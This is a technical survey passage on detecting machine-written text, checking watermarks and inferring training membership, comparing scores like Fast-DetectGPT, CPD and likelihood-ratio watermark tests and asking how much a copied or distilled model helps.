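The more elaborate scores cancel some errors. If a copy's log-likelihoods are 100 nats too low for a passage and for all its altered versions, DetectGPT's result doesn't change. Errors matter only when they differ between a passage and close variants of it.

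Fast-DetectGPT's score can stay the same even under an error that changes every probability. The method can take the weights for its averages from one model, the sampling model, and the log-probabilities from another, the scoring model. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* that the scoring model's temperature then cancels out of the formula. In the rain example, suppose the scoring model is a copy that squares each of the original's probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which is the same as halving the temperature. "Stopped" rises from 0.6 to 0.78 and "sang" falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The KL divergence is about 0.06 nats at the first scored position and 0.12 at the second. If the original remains the sampling model, both passages keep the same scores.

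### What happens when the scoring model changes

In early experiments with models released between 2019 and 2022, the original model had a modest advantage as the scorer. Mitchell and colleagues tested all nine pairings of source and scoring model among GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J, using 200 samples from each of three collections of news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. DetectGPT worked best when a model scored its own text. Some models were better substitutes than others, and GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scorers on average than GPT-J, the largest of the three.

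Bao and colleagues found a smaller drop with their faster method. The average AUROC was 0.989 when each of five source models scored its own text, and 0.968 when GPT-J was the sampling model and GPT-Neo-2.7B the scoring model for all five. The share of pairs in which the human text was ranked as more machine-like than the machine text therefore rose from about 1% to 3%. For GPT-Neo's own text, using GPT-J as the sampling model instead of GPT-Neo raised the AUROC from 0.994 to 0.998.

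In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found that small and partly trained models were the best general-purpose detectors, for text from large models as well as small ones. It was not critical for the detecting model and the source model to share training data or have a similar number of parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a detector works by approximating the source's probabilities. Weak models may detect better because they predict individual human writers badly, which keeps the likelihood of human text low.

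Later work found that large scorers can also do well. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses OpenAI's proprietary models as scorers. Fast-DetectGPT needs the whole distribution to calculate μ and σ, but the API returned only the probabilities of each token in the passage and of the few most likely alternatives. Glimpse estimates the missing probabilities by assuming that they decline regularly with rank.

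Suppose the API reports probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11 for the three most likely tokens, which leaves 0.28 for the rest of the vocabulary. Glimpse's simplest version estimates each further probability as a fixed fraction of the one before. Here the fraction is about 0.72, so the next two probabilities are 0.079 and 0.057. The method doesn't need to know which tokens these are, since μ and σ depend only on the probabilities. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, giving zero probability to all unlisted tokens instead reduced the average AUROC from 0.963 to 0.931.

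The table gives AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT on a mixture of news, stories and medical answers. The results for the three OpenAI scorers use the regular-decline version of Glimpse.

| Scoring model | ChatGPT's text | GPT-4's text | Claude 3 Opus's text | Gemini 1.5 Pro's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo-2.7B, with GPT-J as sampling model | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.807 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.780 | 0.727 | 0.851 | 0.755 |
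| Babbage (1.3 billion parameters) | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.970 | 0.808 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.924 |
| GPT-4 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.895 |

GPT-4 is the best of these scorers on its own text, as expected if fidelity matters, but it does even better on text from Claude 3 Opus, a competitor's model. On ChatGPT's text, the smaller Babbage practically equals GPT-3.5, even though the ChatGPT in this experiment was a version of GPT-3.5. Llama3-8B is newer and larger than Neo-2.7B but does much worse on all four sources. Part of that gap may arise because Neo-2.7B was paired with GPT-J as a sampling model, while Llama3-8B was used without one. *SPADE* (2026), a detection paper that compares against these methods, reports that Fast-DetectGPT's code repository now recommends Llama-3-8B together with its instruction-tuned version.

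Bao and colleagues concluded from the Glimpse results that large models can be good general detectors, contrary to the earlier finding that favored small models. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.954 over five sources, and Babbage averaged 0.919. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier advantage for small models appeared with detectors that alter the text, such as DetectGPT, and most of GPT-3.5's lead over Babbage comes from text written by GPT-4 and Gemini. The ranking also depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. Babbage did better than the larger models when fewer than one human text in a thousand could trigger an alarm.

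### Training a scorer to match the source

If a better match improves detection, tuning a substitute on the source's output should help. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *DALD*. They collected 5,000 prompts and responses, mostly from public records of conversations with the source model, and trained Llama2-7B to predict the responses. This was distillation from text alone, on a very small scale. They then used the tuned model as the scorer in Fast-DetectGPT.

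| Text to detect | Llama2-7B before tuning | Tuned on that source's text | Tuned on GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news | 0.707 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| GPT-4, medical answers | 0.800 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| ChatGPT, medical answers | 0.905 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Claude 3 Opus, news | 0.914 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Claude 3 Opus, medical answers | 0.888 | 0.994 | 0.988 |

The improvement is large, and about 2,000 examples are enough for most of it. Zeng and colleagues attribute it to the closer match between the distributions. But in the last column, a scorer trained only on GPT-4's text detected Claude's almost as well as one trained on Claude's own. They suggest that the commercial models have similar distributions. They may be right, but then the useful information is about how chat assistants write in general, rather than about one particular model. The benefit also depends on the starting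 model. GPT-Neo-2.7B began with an AUROC of 0.890 on Claude's medical answers, and tuning raised it only to 0.900.

The detector can work with a distilled copy even if the copy's likelihoods are far from the original's on unusual text.

A year later, Fu, Guo and Li (2025), in *DetectAnyLLM*, argued that imitation is the wrong aim. They train the scoring model on pairs of human and machine texts to minimise

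|d(human text)| + |γ − d(machine text)|,

where d is the Fast-DetectGPT score and γ is a large target value, set to 100 in their main experiments. This pushes human scores towards zero and machine scores towards γ, whether or not the model remains a sensible predictor of text. ImBD, the earlier method they compare with, includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained scorer and its own starting point. Fu and colleagues dropped the penalty.

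They tested both on MIRAGE, a collection of about 93,000 pairs with text from 17 models, 13 of them proprietary. With the same training data and starting model, the new method reached an AUROC of 0.953 on text generated from scratch, compared with 0.860 for ImBD and 0.777 for untrained Fast-DetectGPT. On human text that a model had rewritten, the figures were 0.923, 0.783 and 0.546. The new objective differs from the old one in more than the penalty, so the KL term can't explain all of ImBD's shortfall. Still, the most accurate scorer in the comparison was trained with an objective that didn't reward accurate likelihoods.

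The starting model's size mattered little when Fu and colleagues applied the same training to three models. The smallest, Qwen2-0.5B, scored 0.937 on rewritten text, compared with 0.916 for GPT-Neo-2.7B and 0.891 for GPT-J-6B. The researchers think Qwen2-0.5B did best because it was the most advanced of the three.

### A direct test of KL divergence against accuracy

Bao and colleagues used Glimpse to compare the two measures directly. They ran it on Neo-2.7B, an open model whose full distribution they could check. They varied how many probabilities Glimpse received and how it filled in the rest, and measured how far each reconstruction was from Neo's real distribution. They then used the reconstructions to detect news articles written by GPT-4.

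The relation between KL divergence and AUROC depended on the detector. AUROC fell as the divergence rose for Fast-DetectGPT and for LogRank, a detector that uses the logarithm of each token's position in the model's list of likely tokens. For Rank, which uses the position itself, AUROC rose with the divergence, and the reconstructions did significantly better than Neo's real distribution. The regular-decline method generally had the largest divergence of the three ways of filling in the tail, but its detection accuracy was equal to or better than the others'.

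This experiment measures how well Glimpse recovered Neo's probabilities, not how close they were to those of GPT-4, which wrote the articles. The result therefore doesn't show whether a scorer with a lower divergence from GPT-4 would detect GPT-4 better. But if KL divergence reliably predicted accuracy, a lower divergence should at least have changed accuracy in the same direction for two detectors as similar as Rank and LogRank. A plausible reason for the difference is that a few very unlikely tokens dominate Rank. A token in position 900 counts 300 times as much as one in position 3 under Rank, but only about 6 times as much under LogRank. By cutting off or distorting the far end of the list, a poor reconstruction may remove more noise than information.

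### Detectors for newer models

The older detectors work poorly on text from newer models. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, tested thirteen of them on text from GPT-5-Chat, usually with GPT2-Large as the scoring model. Mean log-likelihood and Binoculars both had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT had 0.43, which means it tended to give human text the more machine-like score.

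In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Falcon-7B to compute mean log-likelihoods for the output of two open-weight OpenAI models. The AUROC was 0.78 for GPT-OSS-120B but 0.03 for GPT-OSS-20B, which means that the smaller model's text was nearly always less probable than the human text. A tester who didn't know the source, and so didn't know to reverse the usual rule that more probable text is machine-written, would label human writing as machine-written.

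Despite these failures, several detectors from 2026 avoid needing the original model's probabilities by extracting a different signal from an old, mismatched scorer.

Chen and Khisti's SurpMark uses the order of surprising and predictable tokens. It calculates each token's surprisal, or negative log-probability, sorts the values into six or seven levels, and counts the transitions between levels. Language models return to highly predictable tokens after a surprising one more often than people do. SurpMark compares the passage's counts with two reference tables, one from human texts and one from machine texts.

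The comparison uses the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two tables A and B it is

[α / (1 + α)] × KL(A‖M) + [1 / (1 + α)] × KL(B‖M),

where α is the length of the reference text divided by that of the test passage, and M is the average of A and B with the same weights. SurpMark subtracts the passage's divergence from the human reference from its divergence from the machine reference, and a low result points to a machine.

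With GPT2-Large as the scorer, SurpMark reached an AUROC of 0.81 on GPT-5-Chat. Most of the older detectors improved with a stronger scoring model, while SurpMark changed little. In the main experiments, it needed 300 texts from the source model and 300 human texts as references. A service that returns only samples can supply the machine texts, so SurpMark doesn't need the source model's probabilities. The references don't have to match the passage closely. On a benchmark of mixed generators, the AUROC for restaurant and business reviews was 0.90 with references from other reviews and 0.85 with references from scientific papers.

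Detectors can misclassify human texts as machine-written if those texts were in the scoring model's training data, because the model assigns them unusually high probabilities. This can lead to false accusations, but the same effect can help people infer what a model was trained on.

Tang and colleagues instead measure how much a token's probability depends on the earlier text. Their detector, CPD, has Falcon-7B predict each token twice, first from all the preceding text and then from the previous token alone. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the score for the actual token x is

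log [p(x) / q(x)] − KL(p‖q).

The first term is the gain in log-probability from seeing the whole context. The second is the expected gain under the scoring model, so the difference is positive when the writer made more use of the context than expected. CPD sums these differences and divides by their expected standard deviation.

| Detector | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
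| Binoculars | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CPD | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The columns are three collections of human and AI texts. All four detectors use Falcon-7B, and Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT also use its instruction-tuned version as a second model. Falcon-7B is from 2023, and its likelihoods are equally far from those of the recent generators in every row, so the difference in accuracy comes from the formula. Subtracting the expected gain accounts for 33 to 36 percentage points of AUROC.

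CPD's accuracy varies with the text. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detects 80% of the machine texts in GEN but only 37% of those from GPT-OSS-20B. A rival method called NTS, which compares a text's scores at high and low temperatures, detects 60% of the GPT-OSS-20B texts. CPD is also less reliable on edited text. Its AUROC was 0.77 when Tang and colleagues used it to distinguish AI drafts that someone had made more human from human drafts that an AI had edited.

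### What the guarantees cover

A tester can control the false alarm rate without a faithful copy of the original model by scoring a large set of human texts and setting the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it. The detector will then wrongly flag about 5% of similar human texts, whichever model does the scoring. A poor scoring model only reduces the share of machine text that the detector catches.

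A detector's false-alarm rate can change when the text differs from the text used to set its threshold. Tang and colleagues set CPD's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on one collection and kept it for the others, where the rate rose to as much as 7%. Zhou and colleagues offer a public detector that lets users choose the false-alarm rate. They trained it on text from several commercial models and on human writing from eight fields, including medicine, law and news, all written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Using it doesn't require knowing which model wrote the text. But users have less reason to trust the stated rate for other kinds of writing, such as a schoolchild's essay.

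Guarantees about catching machine text are weaker, and some of them assume the original's probabilities. Zhou and colleagues prove that machine text has an average Fast-DetectGPT score at least as high as human text if the source model serves as both sampling and scoring model and its temperature is close to zero. At that temperature the source always picks the most probable token, so nobody can write a text whose tokens exceed the expected value. The proof makes no assumption about how people write, but it doesn't cover substitute scorers or the temperatures that services normally use. It also compares only averages, so the two groups' scores could overlap heavily.

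Suppose the source model's Fast-DetectGPT scores for human and machine text are at least Δ apart. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with enough training examples and under an assumption about how well tuning works, a tuned substitute's score for a passage is very likely to be within Δ/3 of the source's. For example, if human texts score 0 and machine texts score 3 under the source, an error of at most 1 keeps human texts at or below 1 and machine texts at or above 2, so a threshold between them still works.

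That assumption describes what a detector needs better than a small KL divergence does, because it limits the error in the score and must also hold on human text. However, the argument depends mostly on this assumption, because tuning uses only the source's responses.

Chen and Khisti prove that SurpMark's score equals a log-likelihood ratio per token, if one treats the sequence of surprisal levels as a chain in which each level depends only on the one before. SurpMark is therefore a likelihood-ratio test of the kind Neyman and Pearson studied. It estimates both probabilities from reference samples, and the guarantee doesn't involve the source's probabilities. The test's limitation is that it uses only the passage's pattern of surprisal.

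### Finding out which model wrote a text

Holding a stolen model is a clearer advantage for testing whether that particular model wrote a text. A detector that responds the same way to text from GPT-4, Claude and Gemini cannot tell which one wrote it. The natural method is a likelihood-ratio test between the candidate models, and any log-ratio error in the copy shifts the result.

Suppose the original model gives its own 200-token passages a log-likelihood that averages 0.05 nats per token higher than a rival model's, or 10 nats in total. If a copy's log-likelihoods are too low by the same 0.05 nats per token, the original and the rival will look equally likely to have written the passage. The KL divergence between the original and the copy captures this error, but to tell the candidates apart, it has to be small compared with the difference between them, which may be very small for two versions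 of the same chatbot.

The KL divergence does not show whether the test will fail on the rival's text. If the copy overestimates the original's likelihood for the rival's passages by more than the gap between the rival's likelihood and the original's, the test will attribute those passages to the original. The holder can check for this error by scoring passages known to come from the rival, which requires no further access to the original.

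## When does checking a watermark need the model's probabilities?

A developer can make its model's output recognisable by watermarking the text as it is generated, which means slightly biasing the choice of tokens using a secret key. Readers don't notice the bias, but anyone with the key can test for it. The best-known test counts tokens and doesn't use a language model. Knowing the model's probabilities helps mainly when the text is short or allows little choice of words, as in computer code.

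### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme that splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list" anew at every position. A secret function turns the previous token into an apparently random number, which determines the split. The software then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token before it samples. If δ is 2 and the green tokens had a total probability of 0.5, this raises their total to 0.88.

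To test a text, the key holder reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. With T tokens, G of them green, and a green share γ of the vocabulary, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

A person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text when γ is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the text has 130 green tokens, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. A score that high would occur by chance in roughly one of every 90,000 texts.

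Unlike a likelihood-ratio test, the green-list test doesn't need an estimate of how likely a human would be to write the text, because the key randomly determines which tokens are green. About half the tokens in human text are green, whoever wrote it. Repeated phrases can skew that share, but the tester can correct for this by counting each phrase only once.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of the passages scored above z = 4, a threshold that corresponds to about three false alarms per 100,000 human texts. In *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026) applied the test to the more recent Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found AUROCs of at least 0.996 for long answers, news summaries and essays.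 At one false alarm per thousand, the test caught 98.5% of the essays but 75.8% of the long answers.

Other schemes can also be checked with only the text and the key. The detector in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) uses them to compute the chance of a false alarm. *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over keys, and detecting it doesn't require the model either.

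### Giving less weight to tokens the model had to choose

The green-list watermark has little effect where the next token is almost certain. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, adding 2 to its competitors' logits will rarely change which token is chosen. Averaged over possible green lists, the chosen token is green about 52% of the time, compared with 88% when there are many good options. Code has long stretches of almost certain tokens, which add noise to the green count and almost no evidence.

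A tester who has the model can find these stretches by calculating the entropy at each position, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, count only the tokens whose entropy is above a threshold:

z = (Gₕ − γTₕ) / √(γ(1 − γ)Tₕ),

where Tₕ is the number of high-entropy tokens and Gₕ is the number of those that are green.

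Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, replace the threshold with a weight Wᵢ for each token:

z = (Σ Wᵢ over green tokens − γ Σ Wᵢ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ Wᵢ²).

In the simplest version, the weight is the token's "spike entropy", Σ p/(1 + τp) over the vocabulary, minus its minimum possible value. For the watermark settings above, τ is about 0.76. A token with probability 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.007, one chosen from two equally likely tokens gets 0.16, and one chosen from a great many equally likely tokens gets about 0.4.

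Suppose a program has 80 nearly forced tokens, 41 of them green, and 20 open choices, 17 of them green. The plain count is 58 green tokens out of 100, so z is 1.6, which is weak evidence. Counting only the open choices or weighting the tokens raises z to 3.1.

Lu and colleagues applied all three tests to the same watermarked texts, so the differences below come only from the tests. The table shows the share of watermarked texts each test detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

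| Test | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 33.1% | 11.5% | 98.5% |
| Entropy threshold | 45.5% | 40.9% | 100% |
| Entropy weights | 46.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

Using the model's probabilities improves detection a lot for code but hardly at all for news, where the plain count already detects nearly all watermarked text. Lee and colleagues report a larger gain on HumanEval, where their method detects 83.5% of watermarked code and the plain method detects 40.2%, at a false-alarm rate below 5%. But their method also leaves low-entropy tokens unmarked when it generates the code, so part of that gain comes from using a different watermark.

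These tests need only a rough idea of the model's probabilities. Suppose the original gives "stopped", "fell" and "sang" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a copy gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The KL divergence for this token is 0.76 nats, yet the entropy and the weight are the same. Bad weights make the test miss more watermarked texts, but they don't cause extra false alarms as long as a few tokens don't dominate the total, because the weights depend on the text and the colours depend on the key.

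Lee and colleagues generated code with LLaMA2-13B and calculated the entropies with a substitute model, the smaller LLaMA2-7B. Detection declined only insignificantly and remained better than with the plain count. They suggest this may be because the two models share the same training data, so the result is weak evidence of how an unrelated substitute would perform.

Lu and colleagues replaced the original programming problems with one generic prompt, but they didn't test a substitute. On MBPP, the generic prompt lowered the weighted test's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, from 0.830 to 0.600. The plain count scored 0.498 in both cases, so the change removed about 70% of the weighted test's advantage.

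### The likelihood-ratio score

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the probabilities themselves. Their watermarks are unbiased, meaning that the watermarked probabilities, averaged over all keys, equal the original ones. In one version, the key puts the possible tokens in a random order along a line, where each takes up a length equal to its probability. The software discards the first half of the line and doubles the second. If the order is "sang", "stopped", "fell", their probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 become 0, 0.4 and 0.6. If the order is reversed, "sang" gets 0.2, "stopped" gets 0.8 and "fell" gets 0. The average of the two results is the original distribution.

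In the other version, the key supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token at that point on the line, so the key and the probabilities together determine the token.

The score for each token is

s = log [P_w(x | earlier text, key) / P(x | earlier text)],

where P is the original distribution and P_w the watermarked one. Under the second version, P_w is 1 for the token that the key selects, so a match contributes −log P(x). If the token had a probability of 0.5, the match adds 0.69 nats. If it had a probability of 0.999, the match adds only 0.001, so the score automatically discounts forced tokens.

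Hu and colleagues compared this with a key-only score for the same kind of watermark. On news summaries, the average score per token was 0.876 with the model's probabilities and 0.078 without them, so reaching a total of 10 would take about 11 tokens with the probabilities and 128 without. On translations from English to Romanian, which leave less choice of words, the averages were 0.429 and −0.104, so the key-only score could not detect the watermark. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of the probabilities, because the key-only formula is somewhat arbitrary, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

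They also measured what happens when the tester's probabilities are wrong. The table shows the results for summaries with the second version of the watermark, and its last column gives the average number of tokens needed to reach a total of 10.

| What the tester uses | Score per token | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model, article and settings | 0.878 | 11 |
| Key only | 0.078 | 128 |
| Temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.049 | 204 |
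| A different version of the summarising model | 0.041 | 244 |
| Temperature of 1.5 instead of 1 | 0.036 | 278 |
| Correct model without the article | 0.011 | about 930 |

Checking a watermark with a mismatched model works worse than checking it with no model. The same is true of the correct model at the wrong temperature, so a tester with stolen weights who had to guess the service's settings would do better without the weights.

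The score is fragile because a small error in the copy's probabilities can change which token the key selects. Suppose the key's number is 0.62 and the tokens lie along the line in the order "stopped", "fell", "sang", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The service writes "fell". A copy that gives "stopped" 0.65 and "fell" 0.25 selects "stopped" instead, so it gives "fell" a watermarked probability of zero and a score of minus infinity. The KL divergence at this position is only 0.007 nats, but the copy and the original select different tokens for 5% of keys. If every position were like this, a 100-token text would have more than a 99% chance of containing at least one mismatch.

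To avoid infinite penalties, Hu and colleagues assume that the true watermarked distribution is within a total variation distance d of the calculated one at each token, and choose the scores with the best worst-case average. With d = 0.05 in the example, a match on "stopped" adds 0.38 instead of 0.43, and a mismatch subtracts 1.95 instead of infinity. Every result in the table except the key-only one uses this more tolerant score. The watermark that discards half the line is less sensitive. The different summarising model reduced its score from 0.220 to 0.091.

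Only the original model's own watermarked outputs matter for this kind of error. A small KL divergence is therefore more informative here than for detecting human writing, because it limits the total variation distance on typical outputs. But the KL divergence has to be small at every token, under the prompt and settings that the service used.

Inaccurate probabilities from a poor copy don't increase false alarms for the plain ratio. The reweighting is unbiased whatever probabilities it uses, so the ratio for any fixed text averages 1 over all keys and therefore exceeds e¹⁰ for at most one key in 22,000. The guarantee for the tolerant score is narrower because it assumes that unmarked text follows the scoring model's distribution, and human text does not.

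### What the best possible test uses

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, worked out how well any watermark test could do. They treat the watermark and the test as a single design, in which the key selects both the text the model writes and the set of texts the test flags. The designer tries to make the model's text fall into that set as often as possible. Text written independently of the key may fall into it with probability at most α.

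If the model's distribution is to stay unchanged, the best design misses a watermarked text with probability

Σ (P(x) − α), summed over all texts x with P(x) > α.

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and α is 0.05. These probabilities exceed α by 0.85 and 0.05, so the best test misses 90% of the answers. If the model instead writes 20 tokens, each an even choice between two, every text has a probability of about one in a million. With α at one in a thousand, no text's probability exceeds α, so the best test misses nothing.

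This test requires the model and the prompt as well as the key. Huang and colleagues suggest using it to check whether instruction datasets, which contain both prompts and responses, include text written by a particular model.

They also calculated that a test with only the key misses up to 1/e more of the watermarked texts (about 37 percentage points) than a test that also knows the model's probabilities. The worst case occurs when the model's output is too predictable. When α is 1 in 1,000, the increase is at most 37 points if the most probable text has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and at most 0.005 points if that probability is 1 in 10,000.

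In theory, knowing the model therefore gives almost no advantage on long texts. If every token is an independent draw with entropy h, the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to log(1/h)/h as h becomes small, with or without the model. For earlier watermarks, it grew in proportion to 1/h². At h = 0.01 nats, log(1/h)/h is about 460 and 1/h² is 10,000. However, Huang and colleagues prove that a suitable key-only watermark exists without constructing one, and real tokens are not independent draws.

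In practice, tests that use the model can still need far less text than tests that use only the key. On text from Llama2-7B-chat at a temperature of 1, Huang and colleagues' model-based test needed 15 tokens on average with a false-alarm rate below 2%. The green-list test needed 136, and three other key-only tests needed between 93 and 386. At a temperature of 0.3, the model-based test needed 60.5 tokens and the green-list test needed 63. The green-list watermark does well on such predictable text because it changes the model's distribution, while the other designs have to preserve it. Huang and colleagues changed the watermark as well as the test, so their figures don't isolate the value of the probabilities.

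Later work supports this. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) relies on a pivot, a quantity with a known distribution that doesn't depend on unknown details, such as the probabilities of whoever wrote an unmarked text. *A Likelihood Based Approach for Watermark Detection* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2025) uses next-token probabilities along with the key, and reports about 65% more detection power on average than a baseline method for short, unaltered texts. It also examines how to estimate the probabilities when the tester doesn't have them.

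### What a copy adds to the key

A copied model doesn't help someone check for a watermark without the key. This holds exactly for an unbiased watermark, where Hu and colleagues prove that a whole text's probability under the watermarked model, averaged over keys, equals its probability under the original model. The likelihood ratio between "watermarked with an unknown key" and "not watermarked" is therefore 1 for every text, even if the tester has the original model's weights.

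The green-list watermark does change the average. If the original model answers "yes" with probability 0.9, one answer is green and the other red, and δ is 2, the average probability of "yes" over the two possible lists is 0.77. A perfect evaluator might detect this flattening in a long text without the key. But a higher temperature also flattens the distribution, so flattening would be weak evidence of a watermark.

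Someone who has the watermark key can check ordinary prose without any model. A copy of the model helps with code, translations and very short texts, if the tester also knows or can guess the prompt. The developer normally has both the key and the model, so a copy is most likely to help an outsider who has the key but not the weights, such as a platform that checks posts on the developer's behalf. A rough copy is enough for entropy weighting, but the likelihood-ratio score needs a close one.

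*OpenStamp* (2026) is an exception because its test always needs likelihoods. It puts the watermark into the weights of a model that the developer releases publicly, and the test averages

log [probability under the watermarked model / probability under the unmarked model]

over the tokens. The tester needs both sets of weights, and the developer keeps the unmarked ones private. A copy of the released model supplies only half of the ratio. The paper also notes that the score is not a formal statistical test, because its typical value on unwatermarked text varies with the source.

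### What a copy learns from watermarked text

Most of these watermarks act during sampling and don't change the weights, so someone who steals the weights gets the original distribution. A student model trained on the service's answers learns a different one. The distribution it should learn follows from how the watermark works. Lee and colleagues mention that Gu and colleagues studied how watermarks pass from teacher to student in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023).

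If the service always uses the same key, its answers come from the watermarked distribution for that key. Under the green-list scheme, "fell" might always be green after "rain", so the student will see that pair more often than the original model would produce it. Ordinary training rewards the student for learning this pattern. A student that learned it perfectly would have zero KL divergence from the service's output, but not from the original model.

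At positions where half the probability is green and δ is 2, this student's log-probabilities are 0.57 nats too high for green tokens and 1.43 nats too low for red ones. Human text is half green, so its log-likelihood is on average 0.43 nats per token too low, or 87 nats over 200 tokens. The error varies between texts because each green token in place of a red one adds 2 nats, and the number of green tokens in a 200-token human text has a standard deviation of about 7. Two essays to which the original model assigns equal probability can easily differ by 20 nats under the student because the watermark key happens to make more of one essay's tokens green.

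If the service uses many keys, the student's training data approximates the average over them. For an unbiased watermark, that average is the original distribution, so the student learns the right probabilities and inherits no watermark. For a green-list watermark, the average is the flattened distribution, in which the 0.9 in the example becomes 0.77.

A single key can have a similar effect if the watermark depends on more of the earlier text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' basic scheme uses one previous token, so common pairs recur often enough for a student to learn their colours. Hu and colleagues use the last five tokens in their experiments. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences, and the student will see most of them once or never. It probably can't learn an apparently random rule from so few repetitions, so it learns something close to the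 average.

Repeated queries can't be used to estimate a token's probability if the service uses a fixed key and a watermark that determines each token completely. Suppose a copier asks for a thousand continuations of "Rain fell" to estimate the probability of "overnight", which is really 0.1. The first new token will be the same every time, so the copier will estimate either 0 or 1. Hu and colleagues prevent this by recording the contexts the service has already used and leaving the watermark out when one recurs. The later draws then come from the original distribution, but the record has to grow with every answer.

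## Can a copy show what the original model was trained on?

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A novelist might use it to check for their book, or a researcher to check for questions from a later exam. It works because training on a text raises the text's likelihood. The increase from a single exposure is small even in the original model, and a distilled copy can lose it completely even if its KL divergence from the original is close to zero.

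### How the scores work

The simplest score is the loss, which is the negative of the mean log-likelihood used in detection. A low loss suggests that the text is a "member" of the training data, but it can also mean that the text is easy to predict. Suppose a document has a log-likelihood of −600 if the original model trained on it and −640 if it didn't. A tester who sees only the −600 can't tell whether the document is a member or a non-member that is easier to predict.

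A reference model r that didn't train on the text provides an estimate of its difficulty. The score then becomes

log p(x) − log r(x),

where p is the model under test.

If the reference model gives the document a log-likelihood of −645, the score is 45 if the document was in the training data and 5 if it was not. A substitute that takes less computation divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a common file-compression program.

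Min-K% needs no second model. It averages the log-probabilities of the K% least probable tokens, because a text from outside the training data is likely to contain a few very improbable ones. For a 200-token text and K = 20, it uses the 40 lowest values. Min-K%++ first adjusts each token for its position:

zᵢ = (log p(xᵢ) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ is the expected log-probability at that position and σᵢ its standard deviation. It then averages the lowest K% of these values. This is Fast-DetectGPT's adjustment applied to one token at a time. In the earlier example, "sang" has a probability of 0.1 after "The rain" and "stopped" has 0.6, so "sang" gets a z of −2.5. At a position where 900 other tokens have a probability of 0.001 each, a token with the same probability of 0.1 gets +3.

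The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, measures the effect of training directly. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tester trains many models, half with the text and half without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's scores. The ratio is the height of the first curve at the target model's score, divided by the height of the second. Suppose the two groups average −600 and −640, each with a standard deviation of 10. A target score of −610 then gives a ratio of about 55 in favour of membership, and −625 gives about 0.14. The drawback is that the tester has to train so many models.

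### The test that detection and membership inference share

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove under certain assumptions that one statistic is optimal for both tasks:

P_model(x) / P_human(x),

where P_human is the true distribution of human writing. For detection, this follows directly from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, since the two possible sources of the text are the model and a person.

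In membership inference, the two hypotheses concern the model's training. Either the training set consists of N random human texts, or one of the N is x and the rest are random. Koike and colleagues assume that the model has unlimited capacity and fits its training set perfectly. The model's probability for x is then k/N, where k is the number of times x occurs in the set. If q is the probability of x in human writing, the chance of seeing k copies is higher under the second hypothesis by a factor of

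k / (Nq) = P_model(x) / P_human(x).

With a million training texts, a stock phrase with q = 0.001 occurs about 1,000 times by chance. Finding 1,001 copies gives a ratio of 1.001, which is almost no evidence. A page of a novel might have q = 10⁻²⁰⁰, so a single copy gives a ratio of 10¹⁹⁴.

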